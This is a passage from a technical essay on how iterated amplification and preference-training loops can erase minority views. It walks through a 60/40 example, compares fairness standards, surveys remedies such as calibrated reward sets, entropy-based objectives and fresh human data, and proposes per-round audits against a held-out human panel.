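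Pluralists can reply that nobody has observed the considered answers. In a loop, a model would mostly have to predict them, and a model that has already learned to favour A may predict that the forty will switch to A. Yudkowsky himself advises against acting on a guess about what a friend would want unless the friend would readily agree with it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that debate, a scheme in which two AIs argue before a human judge, could amplify a weak judge's biases instead of correcting them.

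Developers can also undo one of these mistakes more easily than the other. If B was an error and the loop kept it, new evidence can still remove it. A real preference is much harder to recover once the loop has deleted the record of it, so developers have good reason to keep the votes and explanations even when the model's answer is A.

### Four standards for a fair output

Suppose the forty still prefer B after more thought and after reading the other side's reasons. Four standards then recommend different outputs:

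| Standard | Output for a firm 60/40 split | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional output | A 60% of the time, B 40% | Each answer's share of support |
| Highest total welfare | A or B, depending on how much people care | Strength of preference |
| Maximal lottery | Always A | Head-to-head votes |
| Both views | One reply that sets out A and B | The reasons for each |

A model that advises many users does not have to give them all the same answer. It can set out both views or ask what the user cares about. If it instead answers at random in proportion to the panel's 60/40 split, and users divide the same way, 52% of them get the answer they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it always gives A. But if it always gives A, the minority never gets its preferred answer. In a loop, proportional output also keeps B in the next round's training data.

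A single decision cannot be divided in proportion to how many people hold each view. A city cannot build 60% of one metro and 40% of another, and an AI system deciding whether to allow an action must either allow it or block it. If the system presents both views instead, somebody else has to make the decision.

That is sometimes the right thing to do. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a driver whose brakes fail and who must quickly swerve left or right, but it says most decisions that matter for long-term safety will probably allow delay. An AI could choose an action that both sides find reasonable, or return the question to people. But if the city postpones its choice, riders who like the present buses get what they want. Yudkowsky would require less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen, which also favours people who are content with things as they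 are.

Xu and colleagues suggest following the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions. In the transit example, the city would build A but record that forty people wanted B, and why. A loop trained on that record would not have to treat the decision as unanimous.

### How strongly people care

Votes do not show how much each person would gain. Suppose design A saves each of the sixty people 5 minutes a day compared with B, while B saves each of the forty 20 minutes. Choosing A saves 300 minutes a day in total, and choosing B saves 800. If A instead saves each of the sixty 20 minutes and B saves each of the forty only 5, the totals are 1,200 minutes for A and 200 for B. If people vote for whichever design saves them time, the result is 60/40 in both cases.

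Halpern and colleagues survey work on how much benefit can be lost because of this missing information. The measure, called distortion, is the total benefit of the best answer divided by the total benefit of the chosen one, in the worst case that fits the votes. Each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with η times the difference in benefit replacing the gap in scores. A larger η means people choose more reliably. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2 when η is large. Taking that bound at face value for η = 20, the chosen answer might provide only a tenth of the best answer's benefit. Preference training with a pooled reward and no KL penalty has a worse guarantee, since its worst-case distortion is at least about η and at most a multiple of η².

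More reliable choices make the problem worse. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes choose B, so inconsistent answers suggest a weak preference. As η rises, people with weak preferences choose as consistently as people with strong ones, and the votes reveal less about strength. Some of the noise that a majority vote removes is therefore useful. In the kidney studies, participants were less consistent when their other answers suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority, though a close decision can still matter a great deal to the person making it. Response times may also help to show how strongly people feel.

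Highest total welfare is a contested standard. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but the first answer scores higher if people's benefits are multiplied instead of added, because nobody does badly with that answer.

### When a lottery gives the minority nothing

A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the possible answers so that no other assignment beats it on average in head-to-head votes. Halpern and colleagues report that it achieves the best possible guarantee of about η/2. Despite its name, the lottery gives the minority no chance when one option beats every other by a majority. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, it always gives A.

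The maximal lottery mixes answers only when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40 people rank metro, tram, bus; 35 rank tram, bus, metro; and 25 rank bus, metro, tram. The metro beats the tram 65 to 35, the tram beats the bus 75 to 25, and the bus beats the metro 60 to 40. The lottery gives the metro 50%, the bus 30% and the tram 20%. Even here the result is not proportional, because the tram gets a lower probability than the bus although more people rank it first.

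### Averaging people's values

Developers might instead average people's values and use the result to decide each case. Researchers proposed this for the Moral Machine, a project that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Each person's values are represented as weights on factors such as the number or age of the people at risk, and the car uses the average weights.

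Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that this gives a minority less than its proportional share of decisions. They study two groups whose members have identical values within each group. The weights of each group form an arrow, and the angle between the arrows determines how often the groups disagree. If the minority's share of the population is α and the angle is φ, the average points away from the majority's arrow by an angle ψ, where

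tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

The minority wins a fraction ψ/φ of the disputed cases. For a minority of 40%, this gives:

| Share of all cases on which the groups disagree | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 50% | 37% |
| 83% | 26% |
| 94% | 11% |

The minority wins a smaller share of disputes as the groups grow further apart, because the groups' opposing weights cancel and the majority's direction remains. A 10% minority wins 7% at the first level of disagreement and 2% at the second.

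These figures assume that everyone reports their values honestly. The majority can also misreport its values to cancel out whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues prove that if the two groups reach a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

Picking one person at random and following their values would give the forty people their way in 40% of disputed decisions on average, and nobody would have a reason to lie. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance. That objection is strong when a single draw settles an irreversible decision, such as a metro line, but weaker when there are hundreds of small decisions with a new draw for each, because the minority would then win close to its share.

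## Which changes to the loop keep minority judgments, and what do they cost?

A developer who wants to keep the forty people's answer can change the records, the reward, the optimiser, the rounds or how the model produces its output. Each remedy addresses a different cause of loss, and a later step can undo it. Researchers have tested restarts and fresh data over many training rounds, but the evidence for the other remedies comes from single rounds, prompting and mathematics. None of the experiments included a full amplification loop, and few measured how often a model gave a minority's answer.

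### Keeping the votes

The easiest change is to store every vote instead of only the winner. Recording the reason for each vote, its date, whether the person had AI help, and an anonymous label for the person also helps. The anonymous labels show whether the same people dissent on every question, and the dates matter because people's views may drift towards the model's.

Most preference datasets have few votes per comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) lists an average of 4 raters per comparison in MultiPref and 3.5 in HelpSteer2. If people really split 60/40, four raters will be unanimous 16% of the time (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴), and the record will then show no disagreement. Ten raters would be unanimous less than 1% of the time, but they cost two and a half times as much as four.

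The simplest way to use the votes is to train the model to copy them. When Skobelev and colleagues trained models on individual survey answers, a few thousand were enough to bring the spread of the models' answers close to that of human answers. But copying also reproduces the panel's mistakes and poorly argued answers, which is one reason developers then use preference training. If that stage uses a pooled reward and a small β, the extra votes do little to preserve B.

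Developers can also change which responses they train on. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes DivPO, a method that filters training data to keep rare but high-quality responses. This depends on a fair measure of quality, because a judge that marks down unfamiliar answers would filter out B as well.

### Several rewards instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues replace the pooled reward with a small set of weighted reward models. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. They measure the error as the squared difference between that weight and that share, averaged over many comparisons.

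For a 60/40 question, a single reward model that ranks A first has an error of 0.4², or 0.16. Two reward models with weights of 60% and 40% can reduce this to zero. But the same weights apply to every question, and on an 80/20 question the closest these two models can get to the majority's share is 60% or 100%, both 20 points off. More reward models allow more combinations, and the researchers prove that the number needed grows no faster than 1 divided by the permitted error.

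Finding a perfect set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, so the method adds them one at a time. The first reward model learns the vote shares, and each later one learns whatever the earlier ones got wrong. Eight reward models were trained on each of four datasets, one of which used model-based scores in place of human raters. Two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single ranking on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six.

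That comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because an ordinary pooled reward with a gap of 0.41 already predicts a 60/40 vote if developers read it as a probability. The benefit should come in the next stage, when developers train a separate model on each reward and send 60% of requests to the models that favour A. The overall split would then stay the same even if each model always gave its favourite response. Halpern and colleagues did not train these models, so the effect on what users would see remains untested. They had the reward models rank 100 candidate responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed.

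Training time grows in proportion to the number of reward models, and developers then have to store and run several language models. The researchers show that developers can remove "outlier" reward models, which disagree with people much more often than necessary, without losing much calibration, but doing so could discard the judgments of small minorities. A reward model that sided with a 10% minority on every question would disagree with people 90% of the time, nine times the lowest possible rate, so it would count as an outlier in a well-calibrated set, while one that always sided with a 40% minority would not.

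### Changing what the optimiser aims for

Xiao and colleagues' method, preference matching, keeps a single reward but replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. The bonus is the entropy of the model's answers (the average negative logarithm of each answer's probability). The model that maximises the average score plus this bonus gives each answer a probability proportional to e^score. For the hundred people, this gives exactly a 60/40 split, whatever the reference model's split was.

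An entropy bonus also rewards nonsense, because far more possible responses are nonsensical than sensible. The practical version of the method therefore excludes text to which the reference model gives a very low probability. The test compared the model's relative probabilities for pairs of responses with the reward model's preferences. At the best settings, the KL divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, reductions of 29% and 41%.

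A large mismatch remains. For comparison, a model that always answered A on a 60/40 question would have a divergence of only 0.51. Part of the mismatch probably comes from the length of the texts, since the test compares the probabilities of whole responses. The method also had drawbacks. The Llama model's average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is from word to word, rose from 4.8 to 5.6. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method is supposed to reward it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the exclusion rule made the model favor more likely text.

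Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but separate two things that the KL penalty combines. In their soft preference learning, β controls only how closely the model follows the reference model, and a new weight, α, controls the entropy bonus. The best solution for two answers is

new probability of an answer ∝ (old probability)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

where p is again the share of people who prefer that answer. Setting α equal to β gives standard preference training. With β = 0.1 and a 60/40 start, B's share is 1.1% at α = 0.1, about 10% at α = 0.2 and 39% at α = 1.

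Developers can raise α only so far before quality falls. Slocum and colleagues got the best results from settings between β and 1, and they suspect that some sharpening helps because it removes raters' random errors. On the hardest grade-school maths problems, their method beat DPO by 10% when a model had 128 attempts at each problem. DPO did better on easier problems, and high α reduced accuracy on the first attempt. Setting α to 0.12 worked fairly well across these tests, but it would raise B only from 1.1% to 2.4%, so it may keep far too little variety for a divided panel.

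For one-word answers, raising the sampling temperature gives the same increase in variety more easily. For longer text, high temperatures soon produced strings of non-words in Slocum and colleagues' tests, while the output of their own method stayed mostly readable.

### Setting a target for each side

Entropy bonuses act on individual responses, so they also spread probability over worse-written versions of the same view. Dierking and colleagues avoid this by letting the developer set how often each perspective should appear and adding a second training penalty for missing those shares. They prove that the best solution changes only how often each perspective appears, so within each perspective the model still favours the highest-scoring responses.

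Suppose the target is 60/40 and the new penalty has weight γ = 1. With β = 0.1, B's share is 32% after training, and it falls only to about 31% as β approaches zero. The share stays below 40% because A still gets a higher reward. Raising γ to 10 would bring it to about 39%.

Their practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one AI judge to identify prompts that involve a given disagreement and another to place each response on a seven-point scale between the two sides. They tried it twice with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rewarding one side of one cultural value while setting a target distribution for another. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second. The method doesn't protect disagreements that nobody lists, and on the value without a target, the probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% in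 the first run and from 82% to 91% in the second.

To save on sampling, the practical version pools the responses to all the relevant prompts before comparing them with the target. A model could therefore meet a 60/40 target by answering A every time on 60% of the questions and B every time on the rest. Developers would have to check each question separately to notice. They also have to choose the target shares, which depend on the standard of fairness they want to meet, and pay for the AI judges. Each run generated about 74,000 responses. Dierking and colleagues did not test whether the method preserved steerability.

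A related method, from *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), takes its target from the rewards. It has the model write a group of answers and penalises the model when the answers' relative probabilities do not match their rewards. On puzzles with many possible solutions, such as planning a short route, a score for solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9%. The method can protect only answers that appear in the group. Once B has fallen to 1.1%, fewer than one in ten groups of eight answers would contain it.

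### Restarts and fresh answers

Restarting each round from the initial model mostly stopped traits from growing in Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments. In an amplification loop, however, restarting would discard the skills gained in earlier rounds, which make the model a useful helper. The restarted model would have to learn them again from the new round's data, and it would also regain the initial model's own leanings.

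Adding human answers in every round stops B from disappearing. In the earlier calculation, making 20% of each round's data new human answers kept B between 18.5% and 25%. If each round uses 10,000 examples, 2,000 of them would be new human answers. At a dollar per answer, ten rounds would cost $20,000.

The cost of fresh answers may be a smaller problem than their quality. They protect B best if they come from people whom the model has not influenced, but amplification is meant for questions that people cannot answer well without help. Unaided opinions on the design of an entire transit system might bring back the mistakes that the loop was built to remove. Developers could instead collect fresh answers to the parts of a question that depend on values, such as how much extra walking a faster line is worth. People can answer those from their own experience, although somebody has to decide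 which parts depend on values.

### Asking for several answers

Some remedies change how people use the model rather than the model itself. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a prompt that tells a model to write several answers and state a probability for each. A model that would answer A every time might then reply "A, 60%; B, 40%". The method needs no training and works with models that developers can reach only through a paid service.

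Later tests of verbalized sampling found drawbacks. *Creative Priming* (2026) used a version that asks for less likely answers. Its responses were more varied than those from the paper's own method, but an AI judge rated their quality lower than that of responses to a direct request. With GPT-5-nano the score dropped from 90.6 to 83.2, and with GPT-5.4 it dropped from 89.7 to 85.2. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 93% of the possible answers with a plain request and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Asking for probabilities explained little of the gap, since a plain request in the same position as the original prompt covered 76%.

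Both studies tested creative or factual answers. For opinions, the stated probabilities must also be right, and Ni and colleagues found them off by an average of 18 points on the most divided chatbot comparisons. A list that includes B at the wrong percentage is less useful as training data, but still useful to an overseer who would otherwise not hear of B.

A developer with several models, such as one for each of Halpern and colleagues' rewards, can have the system pick one at random according to the models' weights, let the user choose one, or run them all and show the answers together. Running them all takes several times as much compute per question, but it avoids relying on one model to estimate views it no longer expresses.

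### Why a remedy has to work in every round

A remedy that keeps 95% of the minority's share in each round would look almost perfect in a one-round test, because B would fall only from 40% to 38%. After ten rounds, about 60% of the original share (0.95¹⁰) would be left, and B would be at 24%. After fifty rounds, B would be at about 3%. To keep 90% of the original share after ten rounds, a remedy would have to keep about 99% in each round.

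These losses multiply because nothing raises B's share again. Some remedies raise it when it falls too low, so the losses level off. The table applies the formulas above to the 60/40 example with β = 0.1. It assumes that people keep voting 60/40, that training reaches the best solution, and that each round uses the latest model as its reference.

| Training objective | B after one round | B after many rounds |
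|---|---|---|
| Standard KL penalty | 1.1% | 0% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 0.2 | 10% | 1.7% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 0.5 | 29% | 27% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 1 | 39% | 39% |
| Target of 60/40, γ = 1 | 32% | 31% |
| Preference matching, ideal version | 40% | 40% |

With soft preference learning, the log odds of A over B settle at ln 1.5 divided by (α − β), so when α is only slightly larger than β, the minority preference shrinks much more over many rounds than a one-round test would suggest. The practical version of preference matching may also do worse in a loop than the ideal one. If developers apply its exclusion rule using the latest model, a view that has become rare enough could be excluded permanently.

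Using a remedy only at the start achieves almost nothing. If the first round uses α = 1 and the second uses the standard penalty, B falls to 1.1%, the same as without the first round. Remedies that act only on the output have a similar weakness. Verbalized sampling might produce B in 40% of the answers, but B's share falls again if developers then train the next round on the highest-scoring answers.

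Combining remedies can work better than perfecting one. If a method keeps 95% of B in the model's own data and 20% of the data is fresh, B's share would settle at 33% instead of falling towards zero.

### A separate loop for each group

Developers could keep A and B from competing by giving each group its own loop. The sixty would oversee one model and the forty another, and the developers would combine the two only at the end. Everyone in the second loop prefers B, so voting and preference training should not remove it. The forty could also use their model to develop their case over many rounds, with subquestions that the sixty might never have considered. At the extreme, each person would have their own loop.

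The final step has to preserve the differences between the separate loops. If developers fit a pooled reward to both models' answers and optimise hard for it, B drops to 1.1% at that step instead of earlier. Training a final model to copy a 60/40 mixture of the two models' answers would keep both. Lambert describes recent commercial training in which specialist models learn separately and are merged in a last distillation, which suggests that this approach is technically feasible. For a single decision, such as which transit line to build, separate loops only postpone the choice, though the people who make it would at least see both cases fully argued.

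The loops also have to stay separate. Training the models on each other's outputs, or requiring both groups to approve every output in turn, would bring back the problems that Zhang et al. and Falahati et al. identified.

Separating the loops also has drawbacks. Five loops need about five times as much training, and each has a fifth of the overseers. Each question then gets 20 answers instead of 100, so chance alone removes 5% of the remaining diversity within a group each round instead of 1%. Mistakes also last longer. If some of the forty prefer the tram only because they have the wrong budget figures, there may be nobody in their loop to correct them. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people on both sides read statements that drew on each other's views, and some changed their minds. The loops could share arguments for people to read without sharing training data, but the models would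 then learn from people who had read the other side's arguments.

#### Who draws the groups?

Suppose developers divide the hundred people into five groups of twenty, each group's loop ends with its own majority's answer, and the five results count equally. A minority can still go unrepresented if the groups are badly drawn, as voters can in a badly drawn electoral district.

| How the groups divide | Loops that end with B | B's combined share |
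|---|---|---|
| Every group: 12 for A, 8 for B | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| Three groups all for A, two all for B | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Three groups with 11 for B; the other two with 4 and 3 | 3 of 5 | 60% |

B's share can be 0%, 40% or 60% depending on how people are grouped, even if nobody changes their vote. Separate loops protect a minority only if people are grouped by which side of the disagreement they are on.

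Demographic groups often don't capture how people disagree. Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Wu and colleagues draw their groups from a fixed list of age and gender, education, religion and ethnicity, which would miss a dispute between riders on different bus routes. Because they lack data on combinations of traits, they estimate each group's size by multiplying the shares of people who have each trait. If 30% of a country has a degree and 10% belongs to a minority religion, the method assumes that 3% are in both groups. A language model then deletes the combinations it rates as implausible, which could remove a small but real community.

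Grouping people by their answers follows the disagreement more closely, but it requires many answers from each person and the anonymous labels that link them. Halpern and colleagues explain that without these labels, many different populations could have produced the same vote shares. If 40% dissent on transit and 40% on school closures, the dissenters could be the same people or mostly different ones. A reward model that favors the minority answer to both questions might therefore match the votes perfectly but represent very few people.

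People could also choose their own group. That respects how they see themselves, but an organised majority could join several groups and win in each. Whoever defines the groups, developers should publish the method and test whether dividing people differently, but still reasonably, would change the result.

### An audit after every round

No remedy is reliable enough to use without checking, and the checks take fewer resources than most of the remedies. Before the first round, developers would choose about 300 contested questions and keep them out of all training. A panel of people who never use the model would answer them, to show how opinion divides on each question and which answer is the minority's. Developers should also include some questions on which nearly everyone agrees. If a remedy makes the model give odd answers to those, it is adding noise rather than preserving disagreement.

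After every round, the developers would ask the new model each question 100 times without mentioning any perspective and record how often it gives the minority answer. They should report every question separately, because a model that gives only A on some questions and only B on others can have the same average as one that gives both answers to every question. With 300 questions, the sampling error in the average is about 0.3 percentage points, so they could detect a fall from 40% to 38%. They should also ask for answers in the model's own words and have people check a sample of the AI judge's classifications.

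Developers would then instruct the model to take each side, and count a question as passed only if the model succeeds at both. A default test alone would miss the kind of steerability loss that Dierking and colleagues found in their DPO models. In an amplification loop, developers should also check whether the model mentions the minority's reasons when the overseer asks it for help, because leaving them out is how a loss in one round carries into the next.

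Each new model should be compared with the human panel, not with the previous model. A remedy that keeps 95% of the minority's share each round would pass indefinitely if the test allowed a 5% loss per round. If the loop instead had to stop once the minority's share fell below 90% of the panel's, the same remedy would fail in the third round. The developers could then go back to the last model that passed and look for the step that caused the loss.

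The panel is the main expense. If 100 people answered all 300 questions at a dollar an answer, the first survey would cost $30,000. Later surveys, run every few rounds, could ask each person only 30 questions and cost $3,000 each. Repeating a few questions would show how much of the disagreement comes from answering mistakes, and adding new members would show whether opinion outside the panel had changed. Published opinion surveys are even cheaper, but the model may have seen their results in training.
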